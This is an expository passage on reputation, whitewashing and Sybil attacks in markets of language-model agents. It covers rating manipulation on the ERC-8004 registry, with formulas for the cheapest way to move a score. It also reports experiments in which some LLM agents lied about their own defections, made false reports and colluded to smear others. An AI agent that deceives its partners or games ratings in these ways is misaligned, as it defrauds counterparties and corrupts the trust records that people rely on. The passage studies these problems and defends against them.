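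*Social Capital and Social Quilts* (Jackson, Rodriguez-Barraquer and Tan, 2012) gives another reason for triangles. It studies people who exchange favours but meet too rarely for any two of them to sustain the exchange alone. It requires that people not want to renegotiate a punishment when it is due, and that the punishment's effects stay local. Every link must then be "supported", meaning that the two people it joins have a neighbour in common. When everyone is in the same position, the networks that meet these conditions are "social quilts", which are cliques joined in a tree-like pattern.

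The third partner gives an offender a second relationship to lose. It doesn't need to carry news, because everyone in the model sees everything. Some innocent people near the offender may also stop cooperating, a problem that Miller and Tan's restitution avoids.

Jackson and colleagues found high levels of support in favour-exchange networks in 75 villages in rural India. Miller and Tan later used data from Indian villages to estimate how strongly people seek out partners with whom they already share a partner. They found a significant effect after allowing for links that villagers left out of the survey. This makes it plausible that people value such partners, but triangles also form because villagers meet through family and neighbours, which software agents would not do.

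### When agents can't see beyond their own dealings

An agent that receives no report of an offence doesn't know whether none occurred or another agent blocked the report, and its guess may affect what it does next. Mihm and Toth (2020) ask in *Cooperative networks with robust private monitoring* which networks can sustain cooperation whatever the agents guess.

In their model, agents first invest in links, and a larger investment makes later cooperation on that link easier. In each round after that, an agent can cooperate on a link or end it permanently for a one-off gain. If agents can see their neighbours' dealings as well as their own, private information imposes no restriction, because everyone linked to a cheat sees the offence and can punish it immediately.

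If agents see only their own dealings, punishment has to spread by contagion, and long routes delay it. Many networks are still possible under a weak definition of equilibrium, which requires each agent's strategy to be worth following under only some consistent set of beliefs. Mihm and Toth then require the strategy to be best under every belief consistent with the equilibrium. In many cases, this stricter requirement means that two neighbours of the same agent must also be neighbours of each other, which shortens the route for punishment.

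In Mihm and Toth's model, robust contagion thus requires triangles, while Miller and Tan construct one form of restitution that works with them. The lesson of both models is that agents who know little about the wider network can rely more safely on partners who deal with each other. Alternatively, by Mihm and Toth's first result, a seller's buyers wouldn't need to be neighbours if each could see the seller's dealings with the others.

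### When one agent relays every message

Many systems of language-model agents are star-shaped. According to *InconLens* (2026), one of the most widely used designs has a central orchestrator that divides up a task, assigns the parts to worker agents and monitors their progress. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes the communication as hub-and-spoke and notes that workers generally can't see the full task. The orchestrator's failures therefore affect all the workers.

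These failures appear to be common. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) attributes a substantial majority of task failures to the orchestrator and only 32.4 per cent to individual workers. That finding concerns planning errors, not suppressed reports, but an orchestrator that loses track of a task could also accidentally lose a report.

Applying Wolitzky's test to these systems is an inference. If ten workers communicate only through one orchestrator, removing it disconnects all 45 pairs of workers. If the orchestrator misuses one worker's output, the other nine can't find out. It can also suppress a report about a worker in order to keep using that worker.

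Inside one company, the orchestrator may have no reason to block a report. A marketplace operator has a reason if it earns a fee on every sale. At a fee of 2 per cent, a seller with weekly sales of 10,000 brings in 200 a week, which the operator could lose by passing on complaints. It might still pass them on if buyers would otherwise leave, but buyers would first have to learn that it was hiding complaints.

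The simplest remedy is a second relay with a different owner. If all ten workers can reach both relays, the network has 20 links and is 2-connected. Linking the workers in a line would also work and add nine links to the original star. Neither change has to affect the orchestrator's control over the work, since the extra links need only carry reports.

A shared channel that everyone can read would come closer to Wolitzky's public announcements. *BusMA* (2026) proposes a shared communication bus for multi-agent systems and criticises designs with a manager or router because they restrict communication between agents. The bus would help with reports only if its operator couldn't delete or hide messages, because otherwise the operator could block reports too.

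Signed receipts would stop the hub from inventing a good record for a seller, but the hub could still withhold a genuine one. If buyers treat a missing receipt as a bad sign, as Carol treats a missing token, the hub could make an honest seller look guilty. In Wolitzky's model, an agent that interferes with tokens risks losing its own partners' cooperation. A hub that only relays messages has no partners whose cooperation it could lose, so sellers would need a way to deliver their receipts without it.

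## Identity: new names, false reviewers and manufactured records

Suppose Bob's report gets past every relay and Carol refuses to deal with Ann. An hour later, Ann creates a new key, registers as Eve and offers Carol the same service. Carol has no record of Eve, so she treats her as an honest stranger. Returning under a new name to escape a bad record is called whitewashing. Ostracism, temporary exclusion and restitution all threaten Ann with losing the trade attached to her name, so they deter her only if switching to a new name would leave her worse off. If new names are free and newcomers get full trust, agents are in effect anonymous, and contagion is the only one of these sanctions that still works.

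### What a new name must cost

Suppose an agent gains $g$ by cheating and returns under a new name in the next round. Let $V_{\text{old}}$ be what it could expect to earn under its established name, $V_{\text{new}}$ what a newcomer can expect, and $f$ the price of a new name. It stays honest when

$$g \le \gamma\,(V_{\text{old}} - V_{\text{new}} + f),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If names are free and newcomers do as well as everyone else, the right-hand side is zero, and even a very patient agent will cheat for the smallest gain.

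The data-cleaning agent charges 2 for a job and saves 1 by not doing it. At a discount factor of 0.9, permanent exclusion would take away future profits worth 9 if the agent could not change its name. If new names are free, newcomers have to be worse off than established sellers by at least $1/0.9 \approx 1.11$. Buyers could arrange this by paying a newcomer only 0.89 for its first job. The work costs 1, so an honest newcomer would lose 0.11 on that job, and an agent with only one job to sell would stay out of the market.

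In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1999; journal version 2001) study whether a population can avoid penalizing honest newcomers for what cheats might do. In their model, a large population plays the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Two cooperators earn 1 each, while a lone defector earns 2 and its victim loses 1. After each round, a share $\alpha$ of the agents leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full record of every name, but an agent can take a new name without losing any payoff.

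In the arrangement they call paying your dues, newcomers always cooperate, and established agents defect on them with probability $q$. If errors are very rare, a newcomer earns $1 - 2q(1-\alpha)$ in its first round, and an established agent earns $1 + \alpha q$ per round. The difference is $q(2-\alpha)$. An agent gains 1 by defecting and has a chance of $1-\alpha$ of still being there in the next round to suffer for it, so it stays honest when

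$$q\,(1-\alpha)(2-\alpha) \ge 1.$$

If 10 per cent of agents leave each round, established agents must defect in at least 58 per cent of their meetings with newcomers. A newcomer then earns about −0.05 in its first round instead of 1. It recovers some of the loss later by defecting on newcomers itself, but over an average stay of ten rounds it loses about 0.53. If a share $\alpha$ of agents leaves each round, the population loses a share $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$ of the value of full cooperation, which is 5 per cent when 10 per cent leave and 14 per cent when a quarter leave. With the payoffs of earlier sections, $b = 5$ and $c = 1$, by the same reasoning established agents defect in 24 per cent of their meetings with newcomers, and the population loses about 2 per cent.

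Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional errors, no equilibrium does significantly better than paying dues. Punishing newcomers when nobody has cheated seems wasteful, and agents could instead distrust them only after a round in which an established agent defected. This would rarely spare newcomers, because in a population of 1,000 where each agent defects by mistake 1 per cent of the time, only about one round in 23,000 would pass without a defection.

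The proof rests on two points. Established agents must earn enough more than newcomers to make whitewashing unprofitable, and the least wasteful way to create that gap is to let established agents take from newcomers, because they then receive part of what the newcomers lose. Starting newcomers on small jobs is less efficient by this measure, since nobody gains from the trade that doesn't happen. But in an open market, small first jobs also limit what a buyer can lose to a faulty or malicious agent, a benefit the model doesn't count.

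### Fees, certificates and collective liability

An entry fee could replace the dues. In the example, a fee of $1/0.9 \approx 1.11$ would make whitewashing unprofitable. The fee doesn't need an authority to decide who misbehaved, unlike a deposit that an agent forfeits for bad conduct. But money matters more to some agents than to others. Friedman and Resnick consider a population in which wealthy agents care about money a hundredth as much as poor ones do. A fee that deters the wealthy would have to be about 111, but a poor agent expects to gain only about 10 from its whole time in the market, so the poor would not join.

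Friedman and Resnick prefer a certificate that each person can obtain only once in a given market. An intermediary checks the applicant's true identity and signs a pseudonym for them. A blind signature lets the intermediary sign the pseudonym without seeing it, much as someone could sign a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Agents without a certificate may still take part, but others defect on them. This makes nearly full cooperation possible again, without dues for honest newcomers.

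A certificate for software agents would presumably have to go to their owner, since one owner can start any number of agents. An owner could still borrow or buy other people's identities. Somebody also has to decide how broad a market each certificate covers. A broader market leaves a cheat fewer places to start again, but also lets others connect more of an honest agent's activities.

Another option is to punish a group instead of an individual. The economic historian Avner Greif described how medieval European towns held merchants liable for the debts of others from their home town. In 2020, Joyee Deb showed that such community responsibility can sustain cooperation even when nobody can verify individual names. In her model, members of two communities meet at random and introduce themselves by name. If one cheats, the victim holds the cheater's whole community responsible.

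Suppose twenty data-cleaning agents sell under one firm's badge, and the discount factor is only 0.3. A single agent saves 1 by cheating and would lose future profits of $0.3/0.7 \approx 0.43$, so even a permanent name would not keep it honest. If buyers leave all twenty after one offence, the firm's agents together lose 8.6, which gives the firm a good reason to prevent cheating. Because the firm knows who its members are, even if buyers don't, it can do this by taking at least 0.57 from any agent that cheats.

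The badge must be hard to replace, or the whole firm can whitewash its record by taking a new one. Collective liability also lets one faulty agent, or one false accusation, ruin the reputations of nineteen honest agents. It therefore suits groups that can choose and discipline their members, such as the agents of a single owner.

### Sybil attacks and trust through vouching

When new names are easy to create, a cheat can also invent false reviewers. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent agents or reviewers. It could create a hundred accounts to praise itself or accuse a competitor, so the number of reports would depend on how many accounts it chose to create.

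A common response is to give more weight to reviewers whom others trust. In 2003, Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina proposed EigenTrust, a method of this kind for file-sharing networks. Each agent $i$ divides one unit of trust among the agents it has had good dealings with, giving a share $c_{ij}$ to agent $j$. A fixed share $a$ of all trust goes to a few agents chosen in advance, with weights $p_j$. The scores $t_j$ satisfy

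$$t_j = (1-a)\sum_i c_{ij}\,t_i + a\,p_j.$$

An agent therefore has a high score if agents with high scores vouch for it. The system finds the scores by starting from any initial values and applying the formula repeatedly until they settle.

In a small network where $a$ is 0.2, Bob is the only agent trusted in advance. He puts all his trust in Carol, who puts 90 per cent of hers in Bob and 10 per cent in Ann, who once served her well. If Ann puts all her trust in Bob, she ends up with 3.4 per cent of all trust. If she instead invents a partner and the two vouch only for each other, her score rises to 8.4 per cent, because the trust Carol gave her now circulates between them. Inventing a thousand partners would not raise her score further, since they can only return the trust she passes to them. If Carol had never vouched for her, Ann's score would be zero however many accounts she created.

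EigenTrust makes the number of Sybils almost irrelevant, but it is not Sybil-proof, because Ann still gains from creating one. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric score that distinguishes between agents can be Sybil-proof. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the agents are. If Dave has the best score in a network, Ann can invent a copy of the entire network, including Dave. The ratings around the copy of Dave match those around the real one, so Ann controls an agent that must get the same score as Dave.

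A score can avoid this result if it starts from an agent that the user already trusts. One method treats each act of vouching as a pipe of limited capacity and measures how much trust can flow from Bob to the agent he is considering. If the only pipe leading to Ann and her Sybils is Carol's, with a capacity of 0.1, none of them can receive more than 0.1. Ann might still improve her rank by refusing to vouch for others, since this can lower their scores. This protection against Sybils also disadvantages newcomers, because an honest newcomer that nobody has vouched for gets a score of zero.

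### A public registry with 170,000 agents

ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for public registries of agents, shows what happens when anyone can create names and write ratings. It defines three registries:

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes it.
- The Reputation Registry stores ratings, each with a number and up to two tags that say what the number measures.
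- The Validation Registry is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They found no Validation Registry operating on any of the three.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
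| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid rating once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of manipulating a score | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

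The 173,473 registrations are a poor measure of how many agents are at work. On Ethereum, 53 per cent never had a link to a file, and 48 per cent came from transactions that registered several agents at once, with a maximum of 182. An owner can therefore obtain names in bulk, though some bulk registration is harmless. One platform on Base, for example, registered 6,975 identities and passed nearly all of them on to separate addresses.

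A name in this registry can also outlast the agent that earned its reputation. Each identity is a token that its owner can sell, so a cheat could buy a good record instead of building one. An owner could also keep the name and replace the model behind it. In Ethereum's discussion thread on the standard, one contributor proposes that validators certify specific running code together with the person who authorised it, because an agent's number alone doesn't show what software acted.

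### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

The Reputation Registry calculates an agent's average rating on request, using whichever reviewers and tags the caller selects, and stores no overall score. Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for such an average to be a useful signal of trust, and find that the registry meets none of them.

**The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale.** In practice, a rating might be a mark out of 5 or 100, a yes or no, or revenue in dollars. On Base, 764 ratings exceed 100, and nearly all are revenue figures. An agent with a quality rating of 80 and a revenue entry of 1,600 would have an average of 840. Using only ratings with the same tag solves just part of the problem. The 19 Ethereum ratings tagged "review" have a median of 4 but range up to 100, apparently because reviewers used different scales.

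**A few false ratings must not be able to move the score at will.** The contract accepts any number between $-10^{38}$ and $10^{38}$. If an agent has $n$ ratings with a mean of $m$, a single further rating of

$$v^* = (n+1)\tau - nm$$

moves the mean to any target $\tau$. For ten ratings with a mean of 70 and a target of 90, this is $11 \times 90 - 10 \times 70 = 290$. A long record offers little protection. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero.

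Capping ratings at 100 rules out such extreme values, but an attacker can still submit many ratings of 100. The number it needs is

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{n(\tau - m)}{100 - \tau} \right\rceil,$$

or 20 in the example, which would cost about 5 cents on Base. Most real agents are easier targets because they have few ratings. Among ratings that appear to use a scale of 0 to 100, Xiong and colleagues find that the median agent on each chain needs just one more top rating to reach 90. Damaging a competitor can also take fewer ratings than promoting oneself. Four ratings of zero would bring the agent in the example down from 70 to 50.

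A median resists extreme values much better than a mean. If ten honest ratings are 55, 60, 62, 65, 68, 72, 75, 78, 80 and 85, their mean and median are both 70. One false rating of 290, or of a billion, moves the median only to 72. To lift it to 90, an attacker has to submit ten ratings of 100, which is still half as many as the capped mean would require. The median takes fewer because it jumps once false ratings are as numerous as honest ones, while the mean of ratings capped at 100 is hard to push close to 100. Neither method stops an attacker that can create as many reviewers as it likes, and on Base each one costs under 3 cents.

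**Each rating must come from a real dealing.** The contract does not require proof. Reviewers can link to a file with evidence of a payment or a task, but 98.7 to 100 per cent of ratings, depending on the chain, have neither. Some reviewers might have paid without saying so, so Xiong and colleagues checked payments on Base. Only 6.2 per cent of reviewers there had ever sent a payment of the type x402 uses to anyone. The check misses customers who paid another way or used a free service, but without evidence a buyer still can't tell those customers from invented ones.

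**Manipulation must cost more than it can bring in.** The median cost of manipulation is the transaction fee for a single rating. On Base, the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70, or 259 times that fee. The comparison is rough, because an attacker would not gain all of an agent's past income, and 70 cents is little to gain anyway. But the fee would stay the same if the agent handled jobs worth thousands of dollars.

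### Who writes the ratings

The contract's only rule against false reviewers is that an agent's owner or authorised operator can't rate it. An owner can get round this by sending a small sum to a new wallet and rating the agent from there.

Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's wallet got its first funds, and flagged reviewers whose funds led back to the same source. They flagged most reviewers on every chain. When they removed those reviewers' ratings, 86.8 per cent of the rated agents on Base and 77.9 per cent on BSC had no ratings left.

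A shared source of funds does not prove that one party controls the wallets. The rule excludes smart contracts as sources, but an exchange may send thousands of unrelated customers their first funds from an ordinary account, so some of the flagged reviewers may be honest. The behaviour of the largest groups is stronger evidence of common control. On BSC, 20 wallets with a common source wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all ratings on that chain, and 73 per cent of those ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction.

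For agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by a median of 9 on BSC. Xiong and colleagues think such patterns fit automated rating better than independent reviews. They did not establish whether anyone chose a bad agent or lost money because of the flagged ratings.

### The intended defences

The standard's designers expected users to select reviewers and tags, and other companies to build better scores from the public data. The standard does not present an average of all ratings as trustworthy, and an earlier Ethereum text of it included a warning that Sybil attacks could inflate the reputation of fake agents. The study is therefore strong evidence against using the raw scores, but weaker evidence against a public record that others interpret.

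But the interpreters have little data to work with. Buyers need to know which reviewers are reliable, and Xiong and colleagues found that the expected system for rating reviewers does not yet exist. Methods like EigenTrust need agents to rate each other, but *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* reports that they rarely do and that most feedback comes from ordinary wallets. A separate Ethereum proposal would let participants record whom they trust, withdraw that trust and later restore it, which could supply the missing links between agents.

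Companies that compute their own scores also have to decide whether to penalise an agent that receives false praise. If they do, a competitor can harm the agent by buying false praise for it. In a discussion of *ERC-8210*, a proposed standard for agent assurance, one scoring service says it may ignore suspected Sybil reviews instead. CryptoSlate points out that whoever runs the best filters could become a new gatekeeper, with the same power over reports as a central relay.

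### Repairing the registry

Xiong and colleagues make six recommendations:

- Define one test for whether a registered agent is active, and hide those that fail it.
- Give every tag a fixed unit and range, and define one tag for an overall rating.
- Use a median or trimmed mean, and limit how much one reviewer can count. One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.
- Require evidence of a payment or task, or at least show how many ratings have it.
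- Make influence more expensive when more is at stake, for example through a deposit that a reviewer can lose.
- Group wallets that appear to belong to one party, limit each group's influence, and stop an owner's whole group from rating its agents.

They have not tested these changes. A median and a limit per reviewer achieve little if one party can pose as a hundred reviewers, so both depend heavily on grouping wallets by their funding. That grouping would catch today's careless operators, but others could learn to avoid it by funding their wallets through an exchange.

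Payment records alone don't solve the problem either. An evidentiary report is credible because neither partner can forge the other's signature, but an owner that holds both keys can fake the whole transaction. It could send $100 from a buyer's wallet to its own seller, return the money, and repeat this until it had twenty ratings backed by $2,000 of payments, paying only transaction fees. If the payments had to go through a marketplace that kept 2 per cent, the twenty ratings would cost $40. That would deter fraud on small jobs, but honest customers would pay the same percentage. CryptoSlate also warns that proof of payment may make big spenders look trustworthy.

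Earlier versions of the standard were stricter in some respects. Ethereum's first draft, from August 2025, let a client give feedback only after the agent it hired had authorised it. A later text kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The contract that Xiong and colleagues studied has neither rule. The limit would have blocked the rating of 290, and authorisation would have stopped strangers from attacking an agent with false complaints. Neither rule would have stopped an owner from authorising its own Sybils, and a seller that planned to cheat could have tried to avoid authorising its victim.

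Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the Ethereum team behind the standard. Proposals in the standard's discussion thread up to late June 2026 include extensions to the Validation Registry. One would let a network of validators check an agent's work, so users wouldn't have to rely on a single validator. Another would label each result by the kind of check used, such as repeating the computation or giving an opinion. These extensions would give buyers better evidence about the work, but they wouldn't change who can write a rating.

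Another proposal, *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, deals with whitewashing across blockchains. An agent links its identities on several chains to one main account, and a penalty stays on that account even if the agent removes the link to the chain where it misbehaved. The agent therefore can't escape a penalty while keeping the rest of its reputation, but its owner can abandon the account and start again, so newcomers would still need to earn trust.

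### Ratings tied to a task and a method of checking

Even an honest rating may be a poor guide to how well an agent will do the particular job a buyer has in mind. In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose keeping a separate record for each type of task. Every entry would record who did the work, how it was checked, the outcome and how strong the check was. An expert's attempt to break a piece of software would count for more than an automated test, and recent results would count for more than old ones.

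In one example, a buyer needs a security audit of a contract that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92 per cent success rate, and ten security tasks that only automated scanners checked. Another has completed 50 debugging tasks at 88 per cent, and 30 security audits at 85 per cent under expert review. A single overall score would rank the first agent higher. The proposed system ignores the debugging records and ranks the second higher, because its security record is longer and better checked. The system might still accept the first agent if that agent put up a larger deposit, which it would lose if it broke the rules.

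This would also make records harder to fake, because a Sybil couldn't create strong evidence just by submitting a number. Attackers would instead target the verifiers, who could take bribes to approve bad work. Chishti and colleagues suggest assigning verifiers at random and having others check their results. Random assignment helps only if the pool of verifiers is not full of Sybils.

The proposal is a design without experiments. It ranks checks by strength but does not say how much stronger one is than another, which is an important omission. To match another agent's ten expert reviews, an agent would need 30 automated tests if each review counts as three tests, but 100 if each counts as ten.

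Keeping a separate record for each type of task also makes an agent a newcomer whenever it takes up a new type. Chishti and colleagues suggest that newcomers could put up larger deposits, start with restricted tasks or complete demonstrations, but they don't settle which would work best. An honest agent that offers five services might have to prove itself five times, while a cheat that plans to use each name once needs to prove itself only in the service where it can steal the most.

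## What language-model agents do when they can report on each other

A record of past dealings keeps agents honest only if they report truthfully and act on the reports they read. The theory assumes that agents do both whenever it benefits them. Language-model agents might fail to see the benefit, or might cooperate even when they have no reason to.

Vallinder and Hughes reported an early test in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Successive generations of agents played a donation game in which each donor could see how the recipient had recently behaved. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most and those on GPT-4o the least, but both models are now about two years old. Zhu and colleagues object that the system gave donors this information, so no agent had to report anything. They also point out that the game had a fixed length, so cooperation was not an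 equilibrium.

### Public reports among strangers

In Zhu and colleagues' own system, ALIGN, the agents report on each other. Nine agents running on the same model play the donation game with $b = 5$, $c = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.99. The experimenters tell each agent that it is self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and that its only aim is to maximise its payoff. The game lasts for 36 donations, one for each possible pair of agents, and each agent gives four times and receives four times.

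After each decision, the recipient writes a message about the donor in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. Every agent can read every message for the rest of the game. Zhu and colleagues call this gossip, but the messages form a public record and aren't passed from agent to agent.

The table shows how often donors cooperated, averaged over five runs. In the first two columns, the agents believed the game would go on indefinitely. In the last column, they knew when it would end.

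| Model | No reports | Public reports | Public reports, known end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |

Zhu and colleagues class the last four as reasoning models, although they used the "Instruct" versions of Qwen3 and Kimi K2, which normally answer without reasoning at length first. None of the four ever cooperated without reports, and all of them cooperated in most rounds with reports. But Qwen3's 69 per cent has a standard error of 24 points, so some runs must have come close to full cooperation and others close to none. DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini do reason at length, and their results were much more consistent.

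DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini also responded to incentives largely as the theory predicts. They stopped cooperating when the game had a known end. Cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the discount factor is at least 0.2. When Zhu and colleagues lowered it to 0.1, DeepSeek Reasoner never cooperated and o4-mini cooperated in 1 per cent of rounds. At 0.5, DeepSeek Reasoner cooperated in 80 per cent of rounds and o4-mini in 97 per cent.

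One DeepSeek agent explained its choice at 0.5 by valuing cooperation at about 2 and defection at about −0.33. The first figure is correct. The second is what the agent would get if it defected once and then kept helping others that no longer helped it. If it had never helped again after defecting, it would have earned 0, so cooperating was still the better choice.

GPT-4o Mini cooperated in every round at both 0.1 and 0.5, and almost as often when the game had a known end. Its rise from 36 to 99 per cent is therefore weak evidence that it understood the value of a reputation. In a prisoner's dilemma among five agents, it cooperated 91 per cent of the time without reports and 95 per cent with them. With reports, DeepSeek Reasoner's cooperation in the same game rose from 0 to 100 per cent, while Llama 4 Maverick's reached only 17 per cent.

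The prompts gave the agents considerable help. In the main runs, they included an explanation of how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium. When Zhu and colleagues removed it, DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini cooperated in every round, Qwen3 stayed at 69 per cent, Kimi K2 fell to 46 per cent, and Gemini rose to 91 per cent. But the prompts still stated that all future agents would see the recipient's message and might treat the donor accordingly. The experiment therefore shows that several models can act on the value of a reputation once it is pointed out to them, but not that they would discover this value in an ordinary commercial task.

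All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the differences between them say little about which current models would cooperate.

### Whether strangers could cooperate without reports

Zhu and colleagues say that theory predicts the reasoning models' defection when there are no reports. But their proof that defection is then the only equilibrium assumes that other agents' strategies depend only on public information, which rules out contagion.

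Suppose Ann refuses to help Bob, Bob then refuses Carol, and Carol refuses Ann when chance pairs them. Ann has suffered for her own defection even though no two agents have met twice. She saved 1 by refusing Bob and lost 5 when Carol refused her. If she hardly discounts the future, this contagion deters her as long as it deprives her of at least 0.2 donations on average.

Zhu and colleagues' conclusion would still hold in practice in a market with an endless supply of strangers, but not in a small population whose members can meet again, like the earlier group of eight.

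The experiment lies between these cases, because no pair meets twice but nine agents are few enough for defection to spread back to the agent that started it. Self-interested agents might therefore have been able to sustain some cooperation. The reasoning models defected from their first turn, so they never established any cooperation for contagion to protect.

The same arithmetic shows how much the version with reports favours cooperation. An agent that starts as a donor will be the recipient four times afterwards. If it refuses to help on its first turn, and one in twenty of its later donors hears about this and refuses it in return, it loses 0.2 donations on average, which is enough to cancel what it saved by refusing. In ALIGN, every later donor can read about the refusal immediately.

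Reports that reached only a few neighbours might therefore be enough in this game, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this. The agents' task would also be harder, because each would have to estimate how far a report was likely to spread.

### What a report needs to convey

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the agents needed full sentences by limiting recipients to sending a 1 or a 0. In one version, they told everyone that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning. In another, they didn't explain the digits. In a separate test, recipients wrote messages as before, but donors could also publish their own accounts. The table shows how often donors cooperated in each version.

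| Model | Written messages | 1 or 0, agreed meaning | 1 or 0, no agreed meaning | Written messages and donors' own accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 99% | 100% | 99% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94% | 100% | 87% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 81% | 10% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 47% | 26% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 99% | 20% | 94% |
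| Kimi K2 | 73% | 56% | 3% | 22% |
| Qwen3 235B | 69% | 36% | 19% | 0% |
| Average | 86% | 77% | 43% | 58% |

Average cooperation fell by half when the signals had no agreed meaning. One o4-mini donor reasoned that nobody could rely on signals without a convention for reading them, so receiving a good signal would not benefit it, and it defected. Its recipient followed the usual convention and marked the defection with a 0. Both agents ran on the same model, but the donor did not expect others to read the signals as its recipient did.

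Zhu and colleagues conclude that binary signals can't fully replace written messages, but their evidence is weaker when the signals have an agreed meaning. In that case, four of the eight models did at least as well as with written messages, and the results for three of the others varied so much between runs that the difference could be chance. It seems to matter most that all agents interpret a report in the same way. They can do this with written praise or criticism without prior agreement, because language models have learned from human text what such words mean. A bare number has no such shared meaning, which is another reason for the ERC-8004 registry to define what its ratings measure.

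### False and missing reports

When donors gave their own accounts of what they had done, average cooperation fell from 86 to 58 per cent, and Qwen3 agents stopped cooperating altogether. Five of the eight models stayed above 70 per cent, which supports Zhu and colleagues' statement that ALIGN continues to promote cooperation for most models, but the overall damage was greater than their summary suggests. One Qwen3 agent planned to refuse and then claim that it had helped. It expected the recipient to contradict it, but thought that others might not know whom to believe.

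Llama agents cooperated in 15 per cent of rounds and told the truth about their own actions in 15 per cent, so they apparently lied almost every time they defected. DeepSeek Reasoner agents always cooperated and always said so.

Recipients also sent false reports, although they had nothing obvious to gain. A Gemini agent thanked a donor for cooperating after the donor had refused to help. A Qwen3 agent that had just received a donation accused the donor of defecting and urged everyone not to cooperate with it. These were probably mistakes, but an honest agent that is excluded loses just as much whether the false report was a mistake or a lie.

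Agents did not always condemn defectors either. In the prisoner's dilemma, only 43 per cent of reasoning models' messages about defectors were mocking, complaining or critical, compared with 38 per cent of other models' messages. A neutral message can still warn other agents if it describes the defection.

Zhu and colleagues then added an agent that always defected and never wrote a message. The others became less willing to help it as its record grew. In another test, two colluding agents always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more on average than the colluders.

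That comparison is a weak test, because the regular agents could earn more than the colluders and still lose much of what they would have earned with no colluders present. These colluders were also easy to recognise, since every agent that dealt with one became a victim and could report it. A subtler attacker would deal honestly and lie only about its competitors, so the agents it dealt with would have no reason to doubt it. On the paper's conference page, Zhu and colleagues call for safeguards against false gossip and unfair exclusion.

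### A market with customer reviews

Zhu and colleagues' market of six sellers and six buyers is closer to the trade in data cleaning. A seller can save 1 by making a low-quality product. A buyer can buy a customised product for 3, a standard product for 1, or nothing. The customised product leaves the buyer 3 better off if the quality is high and no better off if it is low. The standard product leaves it 2 better off if the quality is high and 1 if it is low. Afterwards, the buyer publishes a review that everyone can read.

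With DeepSeek Reasoner, reviews raised the share of high-quality products from 11 to 99 per cent and the share of customised purchases from 8 to 95 per cent. With Kimi K2, 99 per cent of products were also high-quality, but buyers chose the customised product only 38 per cent of the time. The buyers may not have trusted the good reviews enough to risk the larger purchase.

GPT-4o Mini had almost always cooperated in the donation game, but as a seller it offered high quality only 13 per cent of the time, even with reviews.

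The market suits honest reporting because only sellers can gain by cheating, as when buyers pay in advance. Reports worked less reliably in an investment game where each agent might be the investor in one round and the recipient in the next. DeepSeek Reasoner agents invested nothing without reports and 70 per cent of what they held with them, but Kimi K2 agents invested nothing in either case.

### When the system supplies the record

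Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested how well agents use a record that is always accurate. The system supplies each agent's history, so no agent can lie about what happened or keep quiet about it. They compared this form of reputation with three other ways of supporting cooperation:

- **Repetition:** the same agents keep playing each other.
- **Mediation:** agents can let a third party choose for them, and it acts according to who else has done so.
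- **Contracts:** agents agree on payments to each other that depend on what each one does.

For mediation and contracts, the agents themselves proposed the terms and voted on them. Under reputation, partners changed at random every round. In the simpler version, agents saw what their partner had done in the last three rounds. In a fuller version, they also saw what the partner's earlier partners had done, and what those agents' partners had done. After each round, the game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing.

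The experiment covered four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a small Qwen3 model. Each was instructed to maximise its own points, and together they made more than 50,000 decisions. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

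| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 |
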